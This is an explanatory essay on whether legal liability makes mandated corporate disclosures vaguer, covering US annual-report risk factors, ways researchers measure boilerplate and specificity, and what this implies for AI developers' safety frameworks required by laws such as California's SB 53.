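# Boilerplate in mandated corporate disclosures as a precedent for AI safety framework laws

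## Why liability for a company's own words might make them vaguer

Many laws require companies to publish documents about themselves. A company with shares on a US exchange files an annual report that includes a section on its risks. A business that collects personal data online usually needs a privacy policy, and a company listed in Britain reports each year on how it follows a corporate governance code. Regulators, and sometimes investors, can then take action against a company over what it wrote or misleadingly left out. This liability for disclosed content is separate from liability for the underlying conduct. A firm that loses customer data, for example, may face one claim over the loss and another over its written promise to protect the data.

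Suppose a company must publish an account of its security practices, and a regulator can fine it if the account is false or the company does not follow it. The engineers want to write that they install security patches within 48 hours. The lawyers will probably propose "we take reasonable steps to keep our systems up to date". That commitment is very hard to break, but a reader learns almost nothing about the company from it. It is boilerplate, meaning standard wording that could appear in many companies' documents. The example shows how legal penalties could give companies an incentive to write more boilerplate, but evidence is needed to tell whether they do.

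Legislators have recently raised the same question for artificial intelligence. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its original framework in its announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) as a set of if-then commitments, which required safeguards once a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone build a weapon. Developers first wrote such documents voluntarily. California's SB 53 now obliges large developers to write, publish and implement one, according to the bill digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the fine for violating one's own framework as up to $1 million, but notes that the meaning of "violation" is still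 legally unclear. The law is so new that it has almost no record to study, but older disclosure rules do. US companies have had to disclose risks in their annual reports since 2005, and researchers have counted the words in these disclosures, compared them from year to year and read the court rulings on them. How much this research can teach about AI frameworks depends on whether similar statements expose companies to similar liability.

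### Length, vagueness and lack of information

A corporate document can be long, vague or uninformative without having the other two faults, though people who complain about such documents tend to mention all three together. For example, a bank might double the length of its passage on cyberattacks because it now describes an intrusion in March, the systems the attackers reached and the cost of the repair, all of which makes the passage more informative.

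Vagueness is a lack of specificity, and a text is more specific the more it names particular people, places, amounts, dates or actions. A specific text can still be useless, as a page of office addresses is to an investor who already has them. A stock phrase from accounting, such as "substantial doubt" about a company's ability to continue as a going concern, may be the most important news in a report.

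Boilerplate can mean vague wording or wording shared with other companies. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) measured the two separately in US companies' risk sections, looking at how few specifics a section names and how much of its wording is common among firms in the same industry. The two measures had a correlation of only 22 percent. A rule that stopped companies from copying one another could therefore leave their disclosures just as vague as before.

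### The incentive to write broadly

Liability may push companies toward boilerplate because specific promises are easier to prove broken than vague ones. If a company promises a patch within 48 hours and takes 50, a plaintiff can prove the failure with the promise and a server log. If the company promised only "reasonable steps", the plaintiff has to argue about what is reasonable. The company also bears the whole penalty if a precise statement is wrong, while readers get most of the benefit of its precision.

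Broad wording helps a company more directly in warnings. US securities law protects a company's forecasts from some lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A warning about "disruption to our operations" covers more than a warning about fire, because it also includes strikes and floods. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026), Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, compared risk disclosures to "a free insurance policy", because investors who have read about a risk cannot later sue on the ground that nobody told them. Court rulings give drafters some reason to think this way. Cazier and his co-authors read more than five hundred judicial opinions on such warnings. When judges found a warning inadequate, their most common reason was that the company had left out a material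 risk.

Companies also copy wording that has already survived a judge or a regulator, because it is safer than anything new. In a 2015 case against the storage company Fusion-io, a federal court accepted the company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language that an appeals court had already approved. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk disclosures and of the comment letters in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ask companies to fix their filings. The firm uses it to estimate how likely a client's text is to draw a letter.

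Companies also add risk warnings more readily than they remove them. Nelson and Pritchard (2014) point out in *Carrot or Stick?* that once a company has described a risk, repeating it next year takes almost no effort, so lawyers presume it should stay unless it has become absurd, as warnings about the "Year 2000" computer bug had by 2001. Deleting a risk that later materialises would look terrible in court. SEC staff also request additions more often than removals. In a random sample of two hundred SEC letters that Cazier and colleagues read, staff asked for a risk to be added in 57 letters and for one to be removed in 7.

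Vague warnings seem to help companies in court, at least those that investors have already sued. Across 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015, judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate when the risk section was longer and when it was less specific. Moving from the first quartile to the third on non-specificity was associated with a 13.7 percent lower probability of an adverse ruling, and the same move on length with a 7.6 percent lower probability. This is the most direct evidence that companies have an incentive to be vague, even though official guidance tells them to be concise and specific. The paper cautions that the link is not necessarily causal, since vaguer warnings may be better in some way it did not measure. The sample also excludes any company whose precise warnings discouraged investors from suing.

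### The incentives to write precisely

Boilerplate meant to protect a company from liability may also lower the price investors pay for its shares. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examined documents for companies' initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015. Ten percent more boilerplate was associated with an average saving of $65,000 in legal fees, but also with market losses of as much as $5 million to $6 million. It was also associated with more securities litigation, even though it is meant to protect against lawsuits. These are correlations, and a company with little good to report might both use more stock phrases and sell its shares cheaply. But if boilerplate causes even a fraction of the loss, it can lose companies more than it saves them in legal fees. Lawyers might keep using it because legal fees appear on an invoice and the money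 lost through a lower share price doesn't.

Large investors have publicly asked for detailed disclosures. When the SEC sought comments on its disclosure rules in 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management argued that even for risks every company shares, such as war or natural disaster, readers need to know how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do. The New York City Comptroller's Office defended the right to sue on the grounds that "Liability drives reliability." On this view, a company that fears a lawsuit has good reason to tell investors the truth early and in full.

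Courts and regulators sometimes punish generic text. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a law firm's survey, describes a ruling for the database company MongoDB, in which the court protected its forecasts because its warnings gave "substantive, company-specific information". An appeals court had earlier faulted another company, Baxter, for warnings that stayed the same while its risks changed. Lack of specificity is the most frequent complaint in SEC comment letters on risk disclosures. But Cazier and colleagues found that SEC staff were less likely to send letters to companies whose wording resembled that of their industry peers. The effect was small, about half a percentage point or less between the first and third quartiles of similarity.

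The best evidence against the simple hypothesis that liability makes companies evasive comes from Nelson and Pritchard. They estimated how likely companies were to face a securities fraud suit, drew samples of 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk firms, and followed their risk disclosures from 1996 to 2010. The high-risk firms wrote more, changed more of the text each year and used more readable language. Before disclosure became mandatory in 2005, their texts were also more informative about how volatile their shares would be.

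This result and the one from the courtroom can both be right. Nelson and Pritchard measured length, revision and readability, none of which counts names or figures, so a company could do well on all three and still avoid particulars. The difference between their groups was also largest in the years when a company with no fear of lawsuits could get away with writing very little. They show most clearly that the threat of a suit, combined with legal protection for companies that give good warnings, gets companies to write and to keep the text current. They don't show whether it gets companies to commit to anything checkable, and the courtroom evidence suggests that it makes them vaguer.

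### Four legal triggers

A company can be liable for what it writes in at least four ways, and the safest way to draft the text differs for each. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them as a single kind of liability.

The plainest trigger is a *false statement*, such as a company writing that it encrypts every customer record when it stores some of them unencrypted. Exposure grows with the number of checkable claims, so this trigger should push companies towards vaguer and, if anything, shorter text. Lawyers can also reword facts as beliefs. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, a law firm's guidance on annual reports, offers sample wording for the start of the risk section that presents the contents as opinion. Another firm, Jones Day, has asked the SEC to go further and let investors win only if they prove that managers either did not believe what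 they wrote or omitted facts.

A disclosure can contain a *misleading omission* even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a company might warn that a fire could halt production at its only factory without mentioning that one did so last month. The natural defence is to add text, which tends to make disclosures longer. It can also make them more detailed because, as Katten notes, even a specific warning gives no protection if it omits essential facts. But a company risks a half-truth only if it says something about the subject, so some will say nothing where the law allows it. *Risk Factor Disclosures Should Not Create More Risk for Companies*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Law, argues that companies may offer less information about the future if warnings themselves become grounds for liability.

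A *broken promise* concerns future conduct, as when a developer announces that outsiders will test every model before release and then releases one that no outsider has tested. This trigger for liability should give companies the strongest incentive to write vaguely, because even an honest drafter cannot know what will happen next year. "We will" becomes "we aim to, where appropriate". Companies can also reduce their risk by promising less but in precise terms, a response that people discuss less. For example, a company might commit to install patches within 90 days because it can easily do so. Liability of this kind may therefore make a text less ambitious without making it less precise, and a researcher who measured only vagueness would miss the change.

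A company can be liable for *failure to include required content* even if everything it says is true. For example, a law might require a privacy notice to list every purpose for which a company uses data, and the notice might omit advertising. This kind of liability encourages longer disclosures, since each item on the legal list needs its own passage. Its effect on vagueness depends on how the legislature drafted the list. A company can meet a duty to describe its approach to testing with a paragraph that any competitor could also have used, but not a duty to state who ran the tests and for how many hours.

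Most regimes combine several of these. A US company that must list its material risks, and can be sued over a false statement or a missing warning, has good reason to write many sentences that are each hard to disprove.

### Telling liability apart from other causes

The hypothesis is that liability causes boilerplate drift, a rise over time in the share of a type of disclosure that is boilerplate. Long, dull corporate documents are not enough to show this. Good evidence would be a law or ruling that raised liability for some companies but not for similar ones, after which the exposed companies' text became vaguer. A weaker sign would be vagueness concentrated in the passages that carry legal weight. Earlier research that Cazier and colleagues cite found risk sections less specific than the rest of the annual report, but a section about events that have not happened yet will always have fewer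 dates and amounts to give. Evidence against the hypothesis would be exposed companies writing more precisely, or documents that carry no liability being equally vague.

Length is especially hard to interpret, because documents grow for reasons other than defensive writing. In Nelson and Pritchard's high-risk group, the median risk disclosure grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. From about 2000, however, these disclosures stayed at roughly half the length of the section in which managers discuss the year's results, so most of the later growth was part of a general lengthening of annual reports. Low-risk firms' disclosures stayed at about a tenth of that section's length until 2005, then caught up quickly once the SEC made risk disclosures compulsory. The new requirement is the obvious cause of that increase.

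Risk disclosures may also have grown because the world has become riskier. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, from February 2026, Paul Atkins recalled that he and his fellow commissioners had expected two or three pages of risks when they adopted the 2005 rule, and complained that companies now file disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers". S&P 500 companies averaged nearly 14 pages in 2024, up from just over 12 in 2020. But those years included a pandemic and a war in Europe, and the US Impact Investing Alliance told the SEC that the material risks themselves had expanded, according to Bloomberg Government. The page counts don't show whether lawyers or new risks caused the increase, so someone would have to read the added pages to find out.

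Frontier AI developers may also loosen their commitments for reasons unrelated to legal risk. Anthropic moved away from hard commitments in February 2026, five months after California's governor signed SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's framework, gave reasons other than the law in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had come to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, and that rigid ones can pull staff away from more useful safety work or tempt them to satisfy only the letter of a rule. He also wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started before SB 53 became law. His account does not rule out a legal motive, since an insider would have little reason to volunteer one, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the law loosened the text.

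## How researchers measure boilerplate in corporate documents

To find out whether liability makes disclosures vaguer, researchers need a way to score vagueness across thousands of documents. They have developed several measures for this, most of them simple enough to work out by hand on a short text. Suppose two valve manufacturers warn investors about interruptions to production. The first company writes:

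> Events beyond our control, including accidents and severe weather, could adversely affect our operations and reputation. Disruption at our facilities or those of our suppliers could have a material adverse effect on our business, financial condition and results of operations.

The second company writes:

> A fire at our Dayton plant on March 3, 2025 stopped production until March 22 and cost us $4.2 million. Dayton makes 70 percent of our valves, and Harlan Steel is the only supplier of the special alloy they contain.

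### Length and readability

Both warnings have 40 words, so counting words doesn't distinguish them. Researchers also disagree about whether a high count is good. Nelson and Pritchard took longer risk sections as a sign of more thorough warnings. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, also expected longer annual reports to be more informative, though they removed boilerplate before counting. Critics of disclosure "overload" see the added length as a fault.

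The Fog index, which Robert Gunning published in 1952, scores how hard a text is to read:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has three or more syllables, and the Fog score roughly equals the years of schooling a reader needs. Both warnings average 20 words per sentence. In the first, 12 of the 40 words are complex, including "operations" and "facilities", so its Fog score is 0.4 × (20 + 30) = 20. The second has only two complex words, "production" and "supplier", not counting numerals, so it scores 0.4 × (20 + 5) = 10. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found a median score of 21.2 in nearly 76,000 annual reports of US companies, so the first warning is about as hard to read as a typical report.

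Fog ignores meaning. Reversing the word order in each sentence of the second warning would produce gibberish that still has a Fog of 10. The formula also counts "supplier" as a hard word and "alloy" as an easy one, though more people probably know what a supplier is. Lang and Stice-Lawrence point out that a company with complicated finances needs complicated words to describe them, so a high Fog may come from the business rather than the writing.

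### Shared wording

Lang and Stice-Lawrence based their boilerplate score on the idea that wording found in most companies' reports is unlikely to tell investors much about any one company. They first flagged every sentence with a four-word phrase that appears in at least 60 percent of the annual reports from the company's home country. Some of these phrases are harmless, such as "as a result of", and others come straight from regulations. To remove them, they excluded sentences with phrases found in more than 80 percent of the country's reports, or in at least 75 percent of reports from all countries. The score is the percentage of a report's words in the remaining flagged sentences.

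The thresholds are judgment calls and vary between papers. Dyer and colleagues (2017) counted a phrase as boilerplate if at least 75 percent of all firms used it in the same year, with no upper limit. A phrase that 90 percent of firms use would count as boilerplate under that definition but not under the one in the 2015 paper, though the papers share two authors. For Japanese filings, Aikawa and Yoshida (2026), in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, used eight-word sequences that appear in at least 30 percent of documents. They suggest the difference probably reflects the smaller units into which software divides Japanese text.

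To score the valve makers, suppose a single competitor has published this:

> Natural disasters could have a material adverse effect on our business, financial condition and results of operations.

The first warning shares 15 consecutive words with the competitor's text, starting at "could have". Because one shared four-word phrase is enough to flag a sentence, all 24 words of the warning's second sentence count as boilerplate, or 60 percent of the warning. Counting phrases instead of sentences would give 35 percent, because 12 of the warning's 34 four-word phrases match. The second warning shares no four-word phrase with the competitor's text, so it scores zero by either method.

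Shared wording can also help readers. Lang and Stice-Lawrence treat similar vocabulary among companies in the same industry as a virtue, which they call comparability. They measure it with cosine similarity, which treats each document as a list of word counts:

Similarity of A and B = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

The numerator multiplies the two counts for each word and adds the results, and the denominator corrects for the size of the lists. If one text uses "risk" twice and "fire" once, and another uses "risk" four times and "fire" twice, the score is 1 because the proportions are identical. Texts with no words in common score 0. A company's comparability is its median similarity to up to 30 industry peers of about the same size.

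The paper found that companies with less boilerplate tended to have more easily traded shares, more institutional owners and more analysts following them. The same was true of companies whose vocabulary was closer to that of US peers. These are correlations, although the differences in the text tended to come before the differences in trading, ownership and analyst coverage. The results suggest that investors benefit when companies discuss the same subjects in the same terms, as long as each company's sentences are specific to it. A standard table of test results, for example, could have the same headings at every company but different numbers.

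### Repeated wording

Stickiness is how much of a document a company carries over from the previous year. Dyer and colleagues measure it by counting the words in sentences that contain at least one eight-word phrase from the previous year's report. In the median US annual report, 67 percent of words were sticky by this test.

The test can miss important changes. Suppose the second valve maker comes to rely more on Dayton and changes "70 percent" to "85 percent" in next year's report. The sentence still contains "Harlan Steel is the only supplier of the", so all 20 of its words count as sticky, even though the new figure may be the most important news in the section.

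Aikawa and Yoshida use a finer measure. Their software pairs each sentence with its closest match from the year before and counts how many characters the company changed:

Stickiness = 1 − (changed characters + characters in added or deleted sentences) ÷ (characters in both years' texts)

The new Dayton figure changes two characters, so the sentence still scores 0.99. Scores run high because the formula divides by both years' text. A company that replaced every sentence with a new one of equal length would still score at least 0.5.

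Cosine similarity can also compare a company's text with its own earlier version. However, longer documents tend to look more alike because they are more likely to contain any given word. Dyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which share prices reacted less to managers' discussions of results when the text had changed little since the previous year. This fits the idea that sticky text contains less news. But a company whose risks stay the same has good reason to repeat itself, so the finding doesn't show that companies are hiding anything.

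Redundancy is repetition within one document. Dyer and colleagues count the words in sentences that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report. These words made up about 6 percent of the median filing. The count almost certainly underestimates redundancy, because it misses repetition in slightly different words. Redundancy may come from the rules rather than the drafters, as when the SEC and the accounting standard-setter both require a company to discuss the same subject.

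### Specificity

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, introduced the usual measure of specificity:

Specificity = number of named entities ÷ total words

Named entities are the names of people, places and organizations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates. Software finds and counts them. The first warning has no named entities, so its specificity is 0. The second has seven (Dayton twice, two dates, a sum of money, a percentage and Harlan Steel), so its specificity is 7 ÷ 40 = 0.175. The average specificity of US risk sections from 2006 to 2011 was 0.054.

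A company can easily raise this score without telling investors anything useful. Suppose the first valve maker's lawyers add some names to their stock sentence:

> As of December 31, 2025, disruption at our facilities in Ohio, Texas or Mexico could have a material adverse effect on our business, financial condition and results of operations.

This version has four entities in 29 words, so its specificity is 0.138, more than twice the average. But its only sentence contains the stock phrase, so its boilerplate score is 100 percent.

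| Warning | Fog | Specificity | Boilerplate (one competitor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20.0 | 0 | 60% |
| Specific | 10.0 | 0.175 | 0% |
| Generic with names added | 24.0 | 0.138 | 100% |

The padded warning is nearly as good as the account of the fire on specificity, but it is the worst of the three on shared wording. This is a good reason to keep the two measures separate, as *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* does.

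A company's specificity score can also fall while it discloses more specific details. Aikawa and Yoshida followed 1,977 listed companies before and after Japan's regulator asked in 2019 for more specific descriptions of risk. Their version of the score divides the number of specific details by the number of nouns, verbs and other content words. The average score fell from 0.055 to 0.049, while the typical risk section grew by about 63 percent. If content words grew at the same rate, the typical company gave roughly 45 percent more specific details.

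The other measures gave mixed evidence on whether the reform had worked. Boilerplate stayed at about a third of the text, readability got worse, and companies revised more of their text from year to year. The small drop in average stickiness, from 0.957 to 0.922, means that the edited share rose from 4.3 to 7.8 percent. The reform could look like a success or a failure depending on which measure was reported. The study also has no comparison group, and the pandemic overlaps with the years after the reform.

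### Checks against readers and markets

Hope and colleagues tested their measure by having accounting students rate the specificity of 95 risk sections. The 94 ratings they received correlated with the software's scores at 0.51. That is respectable for a simple count, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The students also rated only how specific the text was, not whether they learned anything from it.

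The paper also reports that share prices moved by about 4 percent on average, up or down, in the three days around the filing of an annual report, after adjusting for the market. When a risk section's specificity was one standard deviation higher, the move was about 0.08 percentage points larger, a detectable but very small effect. Dates and sums of money contributed the most. The names of people, places and organizations had no statistically significant effect as a group, which supports the worry about padding.

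Companies with specific risk sections might already have had shares that move more. To check, Hope and colleagues matched specificity scores from 2006 with price moves from 2001 to 2004, before risk sections were compulsory, and found no relationship. They also studied forecasts by Morgan Stanley analysts, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share. A wide gap between the two values predicted a large surprise later for companies with highly specific risk sections, but not for those with the least specific ones. The sample was only 627 company-years from one bank, but this is better evidence that specific risk sections are useful than a price move is, because it compares the analysts' judgment with what happened afterwards.

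Readers can react to a text that hasn't informed them. In the experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures*, people were more willing to invest when the possible causes of a problem were described more specifically, because the uncertainty felt more knowable. A company could create that feeling with details that have little to do with how likely the problem is.

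### Topic models and trained classifiers

To find which subjects are responsible for the boilerplate in a document, which phrase counts don't show, researchers often use latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). This statistical method sorts words into topics according to how often they appear in the same documents. Without being given a list of topics, the program might group "actuarial", "retirement" and "benefit" because they tend to occur together, and a researcher would then label the group "pensions". LDA describes each document as a mixture of topics, for example 1.5 percent pensions and 4 percent taxes.

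Researchers have to choose the number of topics. Dyer and colleagues chose 150, partly because adding more improved the statistical fit only a little. They also showed two people sets of six words, five from one topic and one that didn't belong, and asked them to find the odd one out. In "debt, loan, facility, term, inventory, revolving", it is "inventory". The two people agreed with the model 86 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing, and agreed less often when the model had more topics. Dyer and colleagues then assigned each paragraph to its main topic and calculated boilerplate, specificity and the other measures separately for each topic, which let them trace changes in annual reports to particular disclosure rules.

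LDA ignores word order, so it can't detect vagueness by itself. It would probably assign "We test our backups every week" and "we may not test our backups" to the same topic.

A trained classifier comes closer to measuring vagueness directly. People label a few thousand sentences as clear or vague, and a language model learns to predict the labels for new sentences. Unlike a list of vague words, the model can use context. For example, "may" is vague in "we may share your data" but clear in "you may delete your account at any time", where it grants a right. Researchers have built such classifiers for privacy policies, among other documents.

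The results depend on the labels, however, and people often disagree about what is vague. A classifier that judges one sentence at a time will also miss a definition in the next. A classifier trained on one kind of document may not work well on another. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of what annual reports disclose about AI, notes that general-purpose word lists misclassified financial language and that researchers have since adapted models to particular fields, such as ClimateBERT for text about climate.

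### Large language models as measuring instruments

Since 2023, researchers have also used general-purpose language models to analyze whole documents. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev had GPT-3.5 summarize managers' discussions of results and transcripts of calls with investors, then compared the length of each original with its summary. They call a text bloated if it is much longer than its summary. A 5,000-word section that the model cuts to 1,000 words, for example, is apparently five times as long as it needed to be. According to *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024), they found that bloated disclosures can make share prices slower to reflect new information.

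Unlike counting phrases, this method can recognize repetition even when the wording changes. But the score depends on the quality of the summary. A model might shorten the second valve maker's warning to "a fire stopped production at the main plant" and drop the dependence on Harlan Steel. A dense and useful text would then look bloated. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) uses a test that could expose such losses. A model reads either a full disclosure or a summary and estimates the chances that the share price will rise by more than 5 percent, fall by more than 5 percent or stay in between over the next quarter. If the two estimates differ, the summary has probably lost or changed something that matters.

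Researchers can also ask a model how specific a text is, but the answer depends heavily on the model. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of calls with investors and asked for scores on thirteen measures. The average correlation between the models' rankings of the transcripts was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.23 for specificity, the lowest of the thirteen, even though the instructions for specificity listed the types of entity to count and told the models to divide by the number of words.

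Much of the disagreement came from miscounting words. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double, and one model, according to its output, estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Using the correct word counts raised the correlation to 0.47. The rest of the disagreement came from identifying entities, with a median of 12 per transcript for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's. These were inexpensive models, chosen in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less but still substantially. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave reliable rankings on ten of the thirteen measures but reliable absolute scores on only five, so a researcher can be more confident that one text is more specific than another than in either text's score.

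### Measuring a handful of AI frameworks

Most of these measures would work on a frontier AI framework without changes. Word count, Fog, redundancy and specificity need only one document, and stickiness needs two versions. The boilerplate score is the exception because it depends on a large group of similar companies. Suppose there are five frameworks, and a phrase counts as boilerplate when at least 75 percent of developers use it, so four must use it. If one of the four rewords it, the phrase no longer counts as boilerplate, and the other three developers' scores improve even though their frameworks haven't changed.

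A researcher could address this by comparing frameworks with a larger collection of corporate policies on security and risk. That would identify general corporate phrases but not the stock language of AI safety. The researcher would also need to remove wording that developers took from the law itself. Lang and Stice-Lawrence could filter out most such phrases by frequency, but with five documents someone has to check the wording against the statute by hand.

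The entity count would also need a new list of entity types. Standard software identifies people, places and sums of money, but the useful details in a framework are more likely to be the test score that triggers a safeguard or the job title of whoever can stop a release. Aikawa and Yoshida similarly added products, laws and natural disasters to their list for Japanese risk sections.

There are so few AI safety frameworks that people can read them all, which is probably better than relying on a formula. Two or more readers could separately divide each framework into individual commitments. For each commitment, they would record who must act, what triggers the duty and whether an outsider could check it, then publish their answers and disagreements. Ideally, they would not know which version came before the law. Language models could help with a first pass, preferably several from different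 companies so that no framework is graded only by its developer's own model.

The readers would also have to record how demanding each commitment is, since a developer can promise less without becoming any vaguer.

Even a careful reading won't show why a framework is vague. Hope and colleagues found that companies with higher research spending wrote less specific risk sections, probably to avoid helping competitors. Frontier AI developers also spend heavily on research, so either secrecy or fear of liability could explain vague wording. Researchers could separate the two by looking at commitments that reveal no trade secrets. For example, naming the executive who approves a release would tell competitors little, so vagueness on that point would be harder to attribute to secrecy.

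## Risk factors in US annual reports since 2005

### The 2005 requirement

Much of the research on boilerplate concerns the risk section of US annual reports. Companies offering new shares had long listed risks in their prospectuses, and the SEC (1998) revised the rule for those lists as part of a campaign for plain English. An early complaint about boilerplate appeared in October 2005, weeks before annual reports had to include risk factors, in a Reuters article that described risk factors as "almost meant not to be read" (quoted by Hope and colleagues).

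The SEC proposed extending risk factor lists to annual reports in November 2004. According to Rothenberg's summary of the proposal, companies would have to describe, in plain English, the main factors that could harm their business, industry or finances. The SEC (2005) published the final rule the following August as part of *Securities Offering Reform*, which also removed what the agency considered outdated restrictions on selling securities.

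Under the final wording, companies had to disclose "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". This requirement should have discouraged boilerplate, because companies had to put each risk under its own descriptive caption and SEC guidance was to leave out risks that could apply to any company. But managers still decided which risks were material and how to describe them, as *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (Lyle, Riedl and Siano, 2021) points out.

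SEC staff enforced the instruction against generic risks mainly by letter. Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, warned in its report for fiscal 2009 that economic and market conditions could affect the value of its pension assets. Rufus Decker, an SEC accounting branch chief, replied that the warning was "too broad and generic" and that he couldn't see why the risk would be unique to the company.

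Companies responded to the requirement in different ways. Hope and colleagues reprint the risk section that Williams Controls, a maker of vehicle parts, filed in December 2007. It names the company's five largest customers and gives each one's share of sales for three years, starting with Volvo at 17 percent. It also mentions a 2001 product recall and polluted groundwater at the Portland factory. Tennant Company's risk section from March 2010 warns that a long interruption at its computer systems, factories or distribution facilities could hurt the business, but doesn't name any of them. It also warns that Tennant might fail to allocate its resources effectively, a risk that every organization faces. Even Williams Controls ends nearly every warning with a stock phrase about harm to "stockholder value", so a section can be both specific and full of boilerplate.

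### The growth of annual reports from 1996 to 2013

Dyer and colleagues studied the annual reports of 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013, about as many years before the requirement as after it. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Word-for-word repetition within a report rose from 800 words to almost 3,300. The number of words in boilerplate sentences roughly tripled, as did the number in sentences carried over from the year before. Since the reports only about doubled in length, boilerplate's share of the text must have risen by roughly 40 percent.

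The reports also became less specific. Adjusted for differences between companies, the number of named entities per thousand words fell by about 0.7 each year, from a typical level of 51. Readability improved briefly after the SEC's 1998 plain-English rules, then got worse every year from 2000.

Changes in the kinds of companies on the stock market do not seem to fully explain these trends. Bigger and more complicated companies write longer reports, so Dyer and colleagues adjusted for size, debt, losses, age, the number of business lines and other factors. Reports still grew by about 3.8 percent a year, which compounds to roughly 90 percent over the period. The trends were also similar in a constant set of companies.

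They then added measures of each company's litigation risk and of the letters it received from the SEC. This cut the sample nearly in half, but the trends remained. That is evidence against the idea that reports grew because more companies were individually at risk of being sued. But these measures wouldn't detect a general change in legal advice, because if lawyers everywhere became more cautious in the same few years, low-risk and high-risk companies would both write more.

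### New rules as the main cause

Dyer and colleagues grouped their 150 topics into 13 categories. Only the category for text that companies write to comply with SEC rules and accounting standards grew substantially, becoming about ten times as long. Three topics account for most of that growth. The median report gained about 4,300 words on fair value and impairment (what assets would sell for now, and whether they have lost value), 2,200 on internal controls (a company's checks against errors and fraud in its accounts) and 2,100 on risk factors. The next topic, customer accounts, gained fewer than 600.

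The paper concludes that these three topics explain virtually all of the increase in length, but their median gains add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Medians of the parts don't have to add up to the median of the whole. Most companies write nothing about clinical trials, for instance, so drug companies could double their text on the subject without changing its median. The finding is therefore safest if limited to growth that nearly all companies shared. With that limit it is convincing, because text in the compliance category grew by 9,000 to 10,000 words in every industry examined, from food to banking.

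The timing also suggests that the rules caused the added text. Companies wrote almost nothing about fair value before 2007, then added a lot of text about it in 2007 and 2008 as they adopted a new accounting standard. Text about risk factors grew gradually until 2004, jumped in 2005 and kept growing.

The text on internal controls is the best evidence because it both grew and shrank. Companies began certifying their controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2004 and 2005, and the median passage reached 3,900 words in 2006. A new auditing standard then let auditors combine two separate reports into one, which cut the median to about 2,100 words, even though shareholders could still sue over those statements as before.

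Dyer and colleagues also ran their model on 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States. These contained almost no text on risk factors or internal controls before or after the American rules changed. Text on fair value did increase abroad, where a similar international standard took effect at about the same time. Both results support the view that new rules caused the growth. But companies outside the US are generally less exposed to shareholder lawsuits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the liability that comes with it.

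The three topics differ in what makes them hard to use. These are medians for each kind of text:

| Text | Boilerplate | Carried over from last year | Named entities per 1,000 words | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 21.9 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 26.6 |
| Fair value and impairment | 36% | 84% | 19 | 21.5 |
| All text outside the compliance category | 23% | 65% | 54 | 20.8 |

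Paragraphs on internal controls have by far the most boilerplate, probably more because companies and auditors closely follow the wording of detailed requirements than because they fear lawsuits. Paragraphs on risk factors share only a little more wording with other companies' reports than ordinary text does. Their main faults are that they rarely name anything specific and rarely change from year to year.

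Fourteen named entities per thousand words is far below the average of 54 that Hope and colleagues found for whole risk sections. Part of the difference probably arises because Dyer and colleagues sort paragraphs by main topic, so they may count a paragraph about a named customer as text about customers even if it appears in the risk section.

Companies with little to warn about wrote more generic warnings. Dyer and colleagues compared the 20% of companies with the most volatile shares to the 20% with the least volatile. The volatile companies had already written a good deal about risk before 2005, as had the firms that Nelson and Pritchard judged likely to be sued. The stable companies added more afterwards, and their text had more boilerplate, more repetition and fewer numbers. Under the rule on fair value, by contrast, companies with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents,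 added more than twice as much text as companies with few, and neither group's text was consistently more generic.

Hope and colleagues found part of the same pattern within the risk section. Between 2006 and 2011, companies included more specific details each year, but the sections grew faster, so those details made up a smaller share of the text. The same thing happened in Japan after its 2019 reform.

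### Length and updates by 2025

Risk sections have continued to grow since then, though slowly. *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, February 2026) covers 427 companies in the S&P 500 over five reporting seasons. In the latest season, which ended in May 2025, the average section was 14.3 pages long, nearly half a page longer than a year earlier. It contained 32 risk factors, a number that had barely changed in five years, so most of the extra length came from longer warnings.

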